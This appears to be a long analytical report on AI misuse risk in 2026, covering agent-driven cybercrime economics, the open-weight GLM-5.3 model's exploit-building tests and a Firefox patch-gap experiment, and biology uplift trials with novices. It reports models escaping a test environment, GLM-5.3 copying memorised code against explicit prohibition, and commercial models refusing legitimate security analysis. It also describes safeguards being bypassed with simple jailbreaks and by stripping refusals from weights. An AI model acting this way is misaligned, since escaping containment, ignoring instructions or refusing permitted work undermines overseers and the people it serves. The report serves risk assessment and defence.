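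Better-defended targets seem to repel attacks more often. Anthropic reported that in September 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code against about thirty targets, including large technology companies and government agencies, and got into only a small number. The two campaigns had different aims and models, but an offender who only wants money has good reason to look for weaker victims.

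The result depends heavily on how many victims pay. If only one of the 100 paid, the break-even ransom with an agent doing the hacking would rise from $1,750 to $17,500, and extorting the dental practice would again be unprofitable. Competition among offenders could have a similar effect. Once many of them run the same agents, they will find the same weak websites, and a business that has just paid one offender may have nothing left for the next.

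### What still limits a lone offender

Agents make many mistakes, but offenders lose little from a failed attempt. Carlini and colleagues point out that if 10% of attempts fail because the model hallucinated a flaw, the offender loses only about 10% of the value. Mistakes matter more when a person has to correct them. Many of the commands from Aur0ra's agent failed at first, and people had to refine them, according to eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says* (2026). A clumsy attempt can also alert the victim, and a false claim in a ransom note makes the threat less believable.

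This limit is probably weakening fastest. The firewall offender gave up when a plan failed, but the agents in the shopping campaign kept going for hours without help. When they found no weakness in one large company's main application, they searched for other systems connected to the company and reported getting in through a subtle flaw in one. This impressed Fagerland, who has worked in security for nearly three decades.

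Getting paid is harder to automate, because the victim has to agree. An organisation with good backups can recover its files without paying, and one facing a leak has only the thief's promise to delete the data. One of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates claimed that two companies he had also extorted paid him $2,000 and $5,000 through their official reward programmes for reporting security flaws. The agent that Markovic describes avoids negotiation by using its victims' computers to mine cryptocurrency, which presumably earns much less per victim than a successful ransom.

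The offender then has to turn the proceeds into money he can spend. Herley notes that thieves can steal millions of bank logins, but emptying the accounts requires money mules, people who pass on stolen funds. Mules take time to recruit and can identify the person who hired them. This may be why the fraudsters on the Dread forum almost never mentioned AI when discussing how to cash out. Ransoms in Bitcoin bypass the banks at first, but the transactions stay on a public record, and many exchanges that convert Bitcoin into ordinary money check their customers' identities. Many small ransoms also leave more transactions to hide than one large ransom of the same total value.

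As labour gets cheaper, the risk of prison makes up more of the cost of crime. Suppose the offender in the example would give up $1 million to avoid a prison sentence, and the campaign carries a 2% chance of one. That adds an expected cost of $20,000, more than the $17,500 for the agent and the follow-up work. The break-even ransom rises from $1,750 to $3,750. The same risk adds only about 3% to the cost for the person who does all the hacking by hand.

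Agents help investigators in one respect, by keeping detailed logs. A hacker working without an agent rarely writes down each thing he tried and why, but the offender in the OALABS case left a record of both. Banning or reporting an account is less useful if the offender hijacked it, because it is in another victim's name.

Discovery doesn't always stop an offender. Fagerland watched the Chinese-speaking hacker's agents for about two weeks while they went on breaking into websites.

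## GLM-5.3: an open-weight model that builds working exploits

Most of the agents in these campaigns ran on closed models, whose developers could at least ban offenders once they noticed them. Developers of open-weight models can't ban people who run downloaded copies, but so far these models have been less capable. The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. Defenders can use that time to find and fix flaws before anyone can download a model capable of exploiting them.

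### How far behind open-weight models are

In July 2026 AISI estimated that open-weight models lag closed ones in hacking ability by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The 4-month figure comes from 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill, such as working out what a program does without its source code. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on them as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The two models were roughly level at every difficulty, from tasks suited to a data analyst who knows little about security to tasks that normally take an expert with ten years' experience.

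The higher figure comes from simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. One imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then got stuck. Overall, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

A run with GLM-5.2 cost about $46 and completed only about a third of the steps, so its cost can't be fairly compared with 20 hours of an expert's pay. The model may have lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of a long job, and the results don't show which. The simulated network also had no defenders, who might have noticed the attack much earlier. Costs are easier to compare on the short tasks. On those that both models solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17.

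Other estimates are similar. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also rates GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6. Lyptus Research found a lag of 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*. For the newer GLM-5.3, the research group Epoch AI estimates a lag of 6 to 7 months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*), while CAISI estimates about four.

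Epoch AI and CAISI may disagree less than these figures suggest. On 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) wrote in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model scored about the same as the top closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier. That was late March or April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. CAISI's four months, counted back from GLM-5.3's release in August, also lead to April. Part of the difference may be that GLM-5.3 was already two months old when Epoch published its figure.

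Open-weight models can become much more dangerous even if their lag behind closed models stays the same. Lyptus Research measures hacking ability by how long a task takes a human, and finds that the length of the tasks models can handle has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. It estimates that the lag is also 5.7 months, so at any given time open-weight models can handle tasks about half as long as the best closed models can. When closed models can handle three-hour tasks, open-weight models can handle 90-minute ones. Two doublings later, the limits are 12 hours for closed models and six for open-weight models, which is more than closed models could handle at the start.

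AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the gap has broadly held. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. On three new simulated networks with stronger defences, the model did about as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5 from June, though neither completed the hardest network.

### The staged release

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. Because the model had become so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, the company held back the weights for two weeks to test it and strengthen its safeguards. During that time, only selected security partners could use it, in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI, a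 Beijing consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly citing safety as the reason for such a delay.

Z.ai called the hacking ability "emergent" and said it had developed faster than expected. But Axios reports that the company had specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise. Z.ai must therefore have expected some improvement, though perhaps not one this large.

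All of the improvement came from further training on the same base model as GLM-5.2 (KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026)). This limits what withholding GLM-5.3 alone could have achieved. GLM-5.2's weights had been public since June, and a well-funded team could in principle have trained them further in the same way, though few individuals could have.

Z.ai's added safeguards included systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training comes with the downloadable weights. The two weeks therefore probably did more for the safety of Z.ai's own service than for that of the public weights, though they also gave the security partners a short head start.

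The weights appeared on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, on 28 August. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control what people did with them after that. The licence requires companies to pass a security review by Z.ai only if they sell access to models and have annual revenue above $10 billion, so a lone offender does not need one. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that Z.ai restricted access for two weeks, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic continue to restrict access to their most capable hacking models.

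### What a private person needs to run it

GLM-5.3 has about 753 billion parameters, which take up 1,508 gigabytes at full precision, nearly a hundred times the memory of a 16-gigabyte laptop. Users can shrink the model by rounding its weights, but this reduces its quality. KIberblick lists a 217-gigabyte version that loses a lot of quality and a better one of 467 gigabytes. The better one would just fit on a Mac Studio with 512 gigabytes of memory, a desktop computer that costs a little over €10,000.

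Even then, long tasks could be slow. When Japan's AI Safety Institute tested GLM-5.3 on building exploits, the model processed an average of 11.3 million tokens, or pieces of words, before it reached the lowest of five levels of success, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). At 100 tokens a second, a home computer would take 31 hours to process that many. Much of this is text the model rereads, which a computer can process faster than new text, but a good exploit could still take days.

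It is much easier to pay a company that hosts the model. At such companies' prices, the Japanese institute's 41 tasks cost an estimated $679, or about $17 each. KIberblick argues that the open release lowers the barrier for attackers less than the headlines suggest, because anyone who can afford the hardware could already have paid $20 for access to a commercial model.

That is right about money but leaves out refusals and bans. KIberblick notes that nobody can block a user who runs the model at home. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 by downloading the weights and running them on cloud servers with data-centre chips, and as a middle option, a private person could rent similar servers by the hour. The cloud company would know who was paying but normally wouldn't see what the model wrote. The Japanese institute also mentions reports of attackers who avoid paying by installing open-weight models in cloud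 systems they have hijacked.

### Why the test scores look so different

By Z.ai's own account, GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models at finding flaws in code but was still well behind at exploiting them. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find a flaw and confirm that it is real, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, slightly more than the 83.8% Z.ai reported for Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% against 78.0% for Mythos 5, according to Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen.

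ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 along with the fix, so it doesn't have to find the flaw. It can earn up to 16 points for each flaw, starting with simple achievements such as crashing the program and reaching all 16 if it can run any code it likes. Z.ai's 54.4% is the share of available points that GLM-5.3 earned, not the share of flaws for which it built complete exploits, and it includes a lot of partial success.

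Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model produced a working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, or 12%, in Anthropic's tests. Mythos Preview did so in 56, or 14%. Anthropic gave no credit for attempts that got most of the way. ExploitBench has 41 flaws, so Anthropic may have given the models ten attempts at each, but even then its percentages would not measure the same thing as ExploitBench's.

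The two measures gave very different results in the Japanese institute's tests, in which GLM-5.3 made one attempt at each of the 41 flaws. It earned an average of 8.34 points out of 16, or 52%, but ran code of its choice in only seven attempts, or 17%. The average score measures how far the model got, while the 17% is how often it finished.

| Assessor | Month (2026) | What it measured | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
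|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | August | Share of ExploitBench points | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% |
| CAISI | September | Share of ExploitBench points, best of three attempts | About 61% | Leading US systems about four months ahead overall |
| Anthropic | September | Attempts that produced a working exploit | 12% | Mythos Preview: 14% |
| Irregular | October | Multi-stage attacks completed at least once | 3 of 13 | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10, on a different set |
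| Japan's AI Safety Institute | October | Share of ExploitBench points, one attempt | 52% | Claude Opus 4.8: 33% |

CAISI's score is higher partly because it kept the best of three attempts. This is a fair way to measure the threat, since an attacker can also try three times.

Test settings can matter even more. When the Japanese institute first ran GLM-5.3, it averaged only 0.61 points, less than GLM-5.2. According to the logs, the model had never submitted anything for grading in 32 of the 41 tasks. The institute then changed how the testing software passed the model's earlier reasoning back to it, and the score rose to 8.34. The institute does not know which of three changes raised the score. A low score on a dangerous ability may therefore mean only that the testers set the model up badly, and an attacker has plenty of time to try other settings.

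Testers can also fall behind new releases. On 2 October the Japanese institute reported that the ability to build advanced exploits had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. It had tested GLM-5.2, but the weights of GLM-5.3 had already been public for five weeks. On 30 October it reported that GLM-5.3 had reached the highest of the five levels on eight flaws, compared with one for Opus 4.8 and none for GLM-5.2.

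Anthropic sells competing models and would benefit if governments restricted open-weight ones, so it has a reason to make GLM-5.3 look dangerous. But its account of the model's abilities broadly matches those of CAISI and the Japanese institute, which also found a large advance. It is also reasonable to conclude from these figures that GLM-5.3 has come close to Mythos Preview, because chance could easily explain a difference of six successes in 410 attempts. However, Mythos Preview dates from April, and GLM-5.3 is well behind the newer Mythos 5 in Z.ai's own figures.

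The security company Irregular tested longer attacks and found a larger gap. Its 13 scenarios draw on real incidents and require a model to choose a path through a network, link dependent steps and recover when something fails. GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment with somewhat different tests, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). AISI had also found that GLM-5.2 was further behind on whole attacks than on short tasks.

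### Memorised code and weak refusals

Some of GLM-5.3's success in finding flaws comes from remembering code it was trained on. Irregular planted flaws in well-known open-source programs and asked the model to find them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that remembered code contributed to about 80% of the successful attempts examined. A model that remembers the original program can notice which lines have changed without understanding why the changes are dangerous. In a separate test, the model repeatedly reproduced code from memory even though Irregular had explicitly prohibited it.

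Closed models do this too, so the problem affects absolute scores more than comparisons between models. The model can still do harm, because the same memory can help an attacker whose target runs popular open-source software. It should help much less against a company's private code, which the model has never seen.

The safeguards did little to prevent any of this. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's attack scenarios. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that Anthropic used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of its simulated tests, and that the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. This comparison matters more for people who use GLM-5.3 through a hosted service, since anyone with the weights can remove the refusals, and altered copies without them already exist.

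CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 suggest why the safeguards are so weak. That model refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, even when CAISI used known jailbreaks. It didn't refuse any of the ten tasks that asked it to build exploits without stating one. Refusing those too would have hindered honest security testers.

### The Firefox experiment

ExploitBench runs V8 without the further protections of a real browser, so an exploit that works in the test may achieve nothing against an ordinary user. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment at Epoch AI in which GLM-5.3 attacked complete browsers.

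The experiment concerned the patch gap, the time between a developer publishing the fix for a flaw and users receiving it. Firefox's code is public, so anyone can read a fix before the next version comes out and see where the current version is weak. Attackers have always been able to use this information, but doing so used to take a lot of time and expertise.

The researchers gave GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours to attack each version of Firefox, using only information that was available when that version came out. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each time, it built a web page that could read a file from the computer of anyone who opened the page in Firefox and send the file to the attacker. The fastest success took 12 hours. The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on an unpublished flaw. Ament and colleagues reported it to Mozilla,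 the developer of Firefox, which fixed it in the version released on 27 October.

The computing for each successful attack cost about $1,000, but the whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. That is more than $16,000 for each of six versions. Some of the researchers' spending served scientific purposes, so an attacker starting from nothing might pay much less than they did, but would probably still pay much more than $1,000 for the first success. Later ones should be cheaper. Firefox now ships updates every week, so someone with a working system could keep up for about $1,000 a week.

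Similar attacks on Google Chrome failed, although the researchers spent about $100,000 on those as well. They don't consider the failure strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger model might succeed. The failure does show that GLM-5.3 can't yet break into every program its user chooses, at least on that budget.

No provider, including Z.ai, refused or intervened. The researchers described the work as a security exercise but otherwise did what a real attacker would do. An individual who wanted to repeat it might therefore not need to run the model privately.

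A successful exploit still has to reach a victim. In the phishing experiment at Braunschweig, one in ten recipients clicked the link in a personalised email, and only those who opened it in Firefox would be at risk from an attack like this. Ament and colleagues say the attack could steal saved passwords and the cookies that keep people logged in to websites. Unlike in ordinary phishing, a victim could therefore lose an account just by opening the page, without typing in a password.

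### Whether harm followed

Many people had predicted serious harm from a model like GLM-5.3, but by early October little of it was visible. Nathan Lambert, who writes an AI newsletter, made the best-known argument from this on 6 October. He reasoned that GLM-5.3 roughly matched the ability that had led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview, and that its weights had been public for more than a month with little public evidence of much change. He therefore thought the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April. He expected that a leak would have led to more security incidents, but by accelerating existing trends.

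People online called what came next "Black October". Lambert describes a surge of critical vulnerability disclosures in the second half of the month, including PHP2Shell and one affecting GitLab, a platform companies use to store and manage code. Security teams were overstretched, and at the end of the month the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals because hackers had apparently stolen billions, though Lambert notes that the industry had a long history of thefts before AI.

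In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) partly revised his view on 30 October. He still largely stands by his argument but is nervous about it, and he no longer thinks "fine" is the right word. He now expects an expensive change in how the software industry works, and he gives more credit to those who warned of a new period of instability. But he still sees a large difference between technology companies having to work much harder and public infrastructure failing. He cites the Firefox experiment, where an attacker with a working exploit still has several steps to complete before anyone suffers harm.

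The number of disclosures is a poor measure of harm. A disclosure usually means that somebody found and reported a flaw, and defenders were using AI to find huge numbers of them. Fasano and colleagues say that organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 in critical software. If defenders report ten times as many flaws because they search ten times as hard, the software is no worse. Users who install the fixes promptly are safer, but those who install them late are in more danger, because attackers can also learn from each disclosure where to look.

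Lambert quotes several predictions he considers exaggerated. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states. Anthropic warned, also in April, that the consequences could be severe for economies, public safety and national security. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz predicted "chaos", which Lambert finds closer to the truth, though he says it has so far been confined to companies that run large digital products.

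Regardless of the October incidents, his argument has a weakness. He used a release in August to judge what would have happened after a leak in April. By then, defenders had had Mythos Preview for almost five months, and some of the flaws that an attacker could have exploited in April no longer existed. The quiet in September may mean that the delay worked, but we would expect much the same quiet if the danger had never been great, so we can't tell from GLM-5.3 what an open Mythos would have done.

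Five weeks is also a short time. By 6 October, the hacker who attacked shopping websites had been running his agents for more than a week, and the public learned of it only later. Slower harm, such as a slight rise in ordinary cybercrime, could go unnoticed for much longer. The absence of a disaster is decent evidence against the worst predictions, such as widespread failures within weeks of release, but we can infer little from it about fraud, theft and extortion by individuals.

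Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, expects harm of this less visible kind. He argues that cybercrime is a complicated economy that doesn't depend on any single difficult task, so a private agent that helps with many tasks could transform it, but a better exploit would not. He imagines criminals running teams of hacking agents that need only occasional supervision to break into networks and spread through them. This is plausible, and the campaigns with closed models in 2025 and 2026 already look somewhat like it. But GLM-5.2 got stuck a third of the way through AISI's simulated attack, so the emergency probably had not arrived with that model.

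Uren (2026), by contrast, argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that if open-weight models soon match the restricted ones, restrictions on closed models cannot keep these abilities away from criminals for long. He thinks a June warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, was based on that belief. Restriction is still useful, though, because open-weight models lag by several months, and defenders with access to the better model can fix a lot in that time.

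### Incidents traced to open-weight models

Investigators have publicly traced few attacks to an open-weight model, and none of the serious ones known by 6 October involved GLM-5.3, according to Blanco. Lambert doesn't link any of the October disclosures or the Binance theft to a particular model. The disclosures and the theft show that software had many serious flaws and that attackers were active, but not what, if anything, GLM-5.3 contributed.

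The campaign against shopping websites is still the clearest case, although the hacker seems to have paid a company to run DeepSeek for him. Some other incidents are less relevant. In August, researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. An agent is the software that lets a model use tools, and an open-source agent can run on a closed model, so the attack may not have involved an open-weight model. It may also have been the work of another state. The breach at Hugging Face during the summer involved OpenAI's closed models, which had escaped from a test environment without any individual setting out to misuse them.

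Attacks will probably remain hard to attribute. When somebody runs GLM-5.3 on a rented machine, the victim sees the attack but usually can't tell which model wrote the code, and Z.ai has no record. The true number of cases is therefore higher than the publicly reported number, but nobody knows by how much.

### Defensive uses

The investigation of the Hugging Face breach is also one of the best examples of an open-weight model helping defenders. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 after the safeguards on leading US models blocked its requests, according to Axios. KIberblick mentions a similar problem in August, when a commercial model refused an open-source maintainer's request to analyse a flaw in his own software.

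Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a defensive tool from the start. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that Z.ai launched OpenVuln, a service that uses the model to scan code for flaws, and invited maintainers of open-source projects to have their code checked. Many of these maintainers are volunteers who could never afford a professional security review. Z.ai says it found 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, some of them about 40 years old.

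Reports differ on how serious these flaws are. Axios reports that more than 1,000 were critical or high in severity, while SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) describes 1,097 as medium to high. Either way, maintainers have to check and repair an average of nine flaws per project, and their backlog grows if an AI model finds flaws faster than they can fix them. Attackers with the same model can also find some of the same flaws.

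Fixes create work too, because publishing one opens a patch gap. Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep security fixes private until they can ship them, and to ship them faster. Weekly updates may already be too slow, because GLM-5.3 needed less than two days to build an exploit. But keeping fixes private helps less than it used to. Anthropic has shown that Mythos can recover the information needed for an exploit from finished Windows updates without the source code, and Ament and colleagues expect open-weight models to improve at this kind of work.

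Companies with more software flaws than they can fix usually decide which to fix first by looking at how severe each flaw is, whether criminals are already exploiting it and how likely they are to start. Japan's AI Safety Institute proposes also considering what current open-weight models can do with the flaw. If a new model exploits a flaw, a company that uses the affected program and hasn't updated it would move that flaw up its list. The institute warns against moving a flaw down just because a model failed to exploit it. It has not yet tested whether its method leads to better decisions.

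## Biological weapons: a trial with novices and a test before an open release

Most severity scales put biological weapons at or near the top because a contagious disease can keep spreading long after the attacker stops acting. A bomb, by contrast, kills only the people near it, and developers can repair a software flaw. Very few people would try to make a biological weapon, and most would fail, but a single success could do enough harm to make even that small risk matter.

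Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. This is weaker than evidence that the models would help, which required a trial with novices in a laboratory.

### A trial in a real laboratory

In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent eight weeks in Cambridge, Massachusetts, trying to carry out the main steps of producing a virus. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. Participants were randomly assigned to two groups: 76 could use the internet but no AI, and 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models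 ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions, so the trial came fairly close to testing unrestricted models.

The trial had five tasks, all with harmless materials: measuring small amounts of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. The middle three were the core of the trial. Participants knew what they had to achieve but not how, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked during 39 four-hour sessions. The staff who judged their samples didn't know who had used AI.

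Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). There was no sign that AI helped people finish, but so few finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The 95% interval puts the success rate with AI anywhere from about a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times that rate. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size would miss a doubling of the odds of success nearly two times in three.

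The secondary results suggest a modest benefit from AI. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant across all participants. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. This difference was significant among people who attended nearly every session, but it is weak evidence because it was one of several comparisons. The researchers also divided the work into 22 stages, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of them.

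After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.6. AI may therefore have slightly lowered the chance of success, but it almost certainly didn't raise it fivefold.

A 1.4-fold increase in the chance of success could still matter for a catastrophe. In the earlier example, where 100 people a year attempt a $100 billion catastrophe, it would raise the expected harm from $1 billion to $1.4 billion a year. A successful attack would happen about every 70 years on average instead of every 100.

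The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Participants got a working laboratory and all their materials, which an attacker would have to find, and they never had to combine the tasks into one project. But they had only eight weeks and were not allowed to study in the evenings, restrictions an attacker would not face.

### Why written tests gave a different picture

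Before the trial, written tests had suggested that AI would help a lot. The evaluation group METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. o3 was one of the models the novices could use.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices much the same generation of models as in the laboratory trial, but set them tasks done entirely on a computer. The problems came from eight sets of biology questions and design tasks, and the longest took up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four sets that experts had also attempted. Nearly 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. Only 57 people took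 part, ten of whom answered all the written questions, but the lower end of the 95% interval for the gain in accuracy is still a factor of 2.6, which was the upper end in the laboratory trial.

The usual explanation for this gap is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), an essay from the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, argues that the term covers skills that vary widely in difficulty. People can learn to handle liquids or keep a sample sterile in days or weeks, but learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. Jia and colleagues think that simple skills are enough for the easiest kinds of misuse, so society shouldn't rely on inexperience for protection.

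The trial supports them on growing cells, which supposedly requires a teacher. More than half of the people without AI managed it. But only about one person in 17 completed the core tasks, even with everything provided, so "relatively easy" seems too strong for the work as a whole. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, presumably because some of what a beginner needs is easier to learn by watching than by reading.

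Another reason for the gap is that experts write the test questions, so the questions include the relevant facts and use the right terms. A novice may not know which facts matter, and can't tell a good answer from a confident wrong one. Zhang and colleagues found that the models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them, so the novices didn't get the full benefit of the models' ability. In the laboratory, people who used AI more didn't do better at growing cells, and 40% never gave a model a picture of their work.

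The models' advice was also often wrong. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examines the participants' conversations and notebooks for the DNA task. In the AI group, 60 people had requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as requesting the right ones. But many had also requested wrong pieces of DNA. In their last attempt, 27 people used a wrong combination and four more used a wrong method. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded.

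That is a success rate of 41% for the hands-on part, about twice what the original count implied. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who found the right plan were presumably also more careful at the bench. But choosing the pieces is done entirely on a computer, so better models could remove that obstacle without teaching anyone a manual skill.

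Errors also accumulate, because an experiment depends on many decisions in a row, while a written test scores each answer separately. If advice is right 90% of the time and a project needs 20 decisions, the chance that all of them are right is 12%. People can notice mistakes and try again, as they could in the trial, but beginners find this much harder.

### What the trial says about newer models

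*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, which ran the trial, calls the result a "snapshot", and by late 2026 it is an old one. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 as similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025, four months after the trial ended. Anyone can therefore download a model that is probably stronger than those the novices used. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found and cope better with badly worded questions.

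Even so, a new trial might not find a large effect. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests whether models can plan the kind of DNA work that defeated most of the novices. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, produced an acceptable laboratory plan in 27% of attempts. It had ten attempts at each of 50 tasks and never solved 14 of them. Most failures were near misses in which the model skipped a check that an experienced biologist would make automatically. An expert can repair such a plan quickly, but a novice with ten plans doesn't know which one works, and testing them takes time and materials.

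The trial is decent evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn novices into competent virologists, but weak evidence about what people can do with late-2026 models. Newer written tests are at least becoming more like real laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 routine tasks based on raw experimental data, because earlier tests used tidy charts and images chosen for publication. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes a test in which a model had to carry out a simulated laboratory workflow by itself. If people could hand such work to automated laboratories, their lack of manual skill would protect society much less.

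### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI had to decide whether to release gpt-oss without the trial's results. It published its safety test, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, on 5 August 2025, when the novices in Cambridge had more than two weeks left. For earlier releases, developers had mostly reported how often a model refused harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can change that. OpenAI therefore tried to estimate how dangerous a determined misuser could make the model.

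The researchers imagined someone with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from nothing. Playing this role, they trained a copy of the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing and to become as good as possible at biology, with web search to help. Refusals of unsafe requests fell almost to zero, and its general abilities barely suffered. (OpenAI had also reduced the amount of biology in the original training data, with no clear effect on the scores.)

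They then compared the altered copy with a version of o3 that didn't refuse, and with three Chinese open-weight models. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the copy scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the rest. It usually scored slightly higher than all three Chinese models. On outside tests from SecureBio, it scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing. It fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

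OpenAI had already judged o3 below its threshold for serious biological risk, and other open-weight models were nearly as good as gpt-oss. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the gpt-oss weights.

OpenAI didn't give the competing models the same harmful training, so it underestimated what a misuser could get from them and probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. But the researchers admit that they had limited data and fairly simple tools, so a better-prepared team might have got more out of gpt-oss. Every test was done on a computer, and the laboratory trial suggests that such tests exaggerate the danger from novices, which makes the decision to release gpt-oss look safer in hindsight.

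That reassurance doesn't extend to people with scientific training, who already have the practical skills and can spot bad advice. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases that Anthropic published in September 2026, in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported developing biological weapons. Anthropic blocked them, but the developer of an open-weight model could not have done so.

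### Open-weight models since gpt-oss

gpt-oss has since become part of the baseline for other releases. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) concludes that releasing that open model is unlikely to add catastrophic biological risk, because it scored no higher than similar open models, including gpt-oss. Each such release can raise the baseline for the next.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows how high that baseline now is. Before releasing its open-weight model Beam in November, the company gave four of SecureBio's written tests to 13 open-weight models. On three of the tests, an answer counted only if the model selected all the correct statements and no wrong ones.

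| Written test | Human experts | Beam | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General molecular biology | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
| Advanced research problems | 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |
| Practical virology | 21.1% | 52% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) |
| Laboratory work with human pathogens | 31% | 61% | 61% (Beam) |

All 13 models beat the experts on the pathogen test. The expert scores are rough because some experts answered only questions from their own field, but the gaps are too large for this to matter much. For general knowledge of the subject, open-weight models are now nearly as useful as closed ones.

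CAISI also tested whether GLM-5.2 would share that knowledge. The model answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models tested, and in more detail, though it answered fewer than other Chinese models. Known jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. CAISI scored willingness and detail but not accuracy, so the test doesn't show how useful the answers were. But GLM-5.2's top score in virology suggests that many of them would be accurate.

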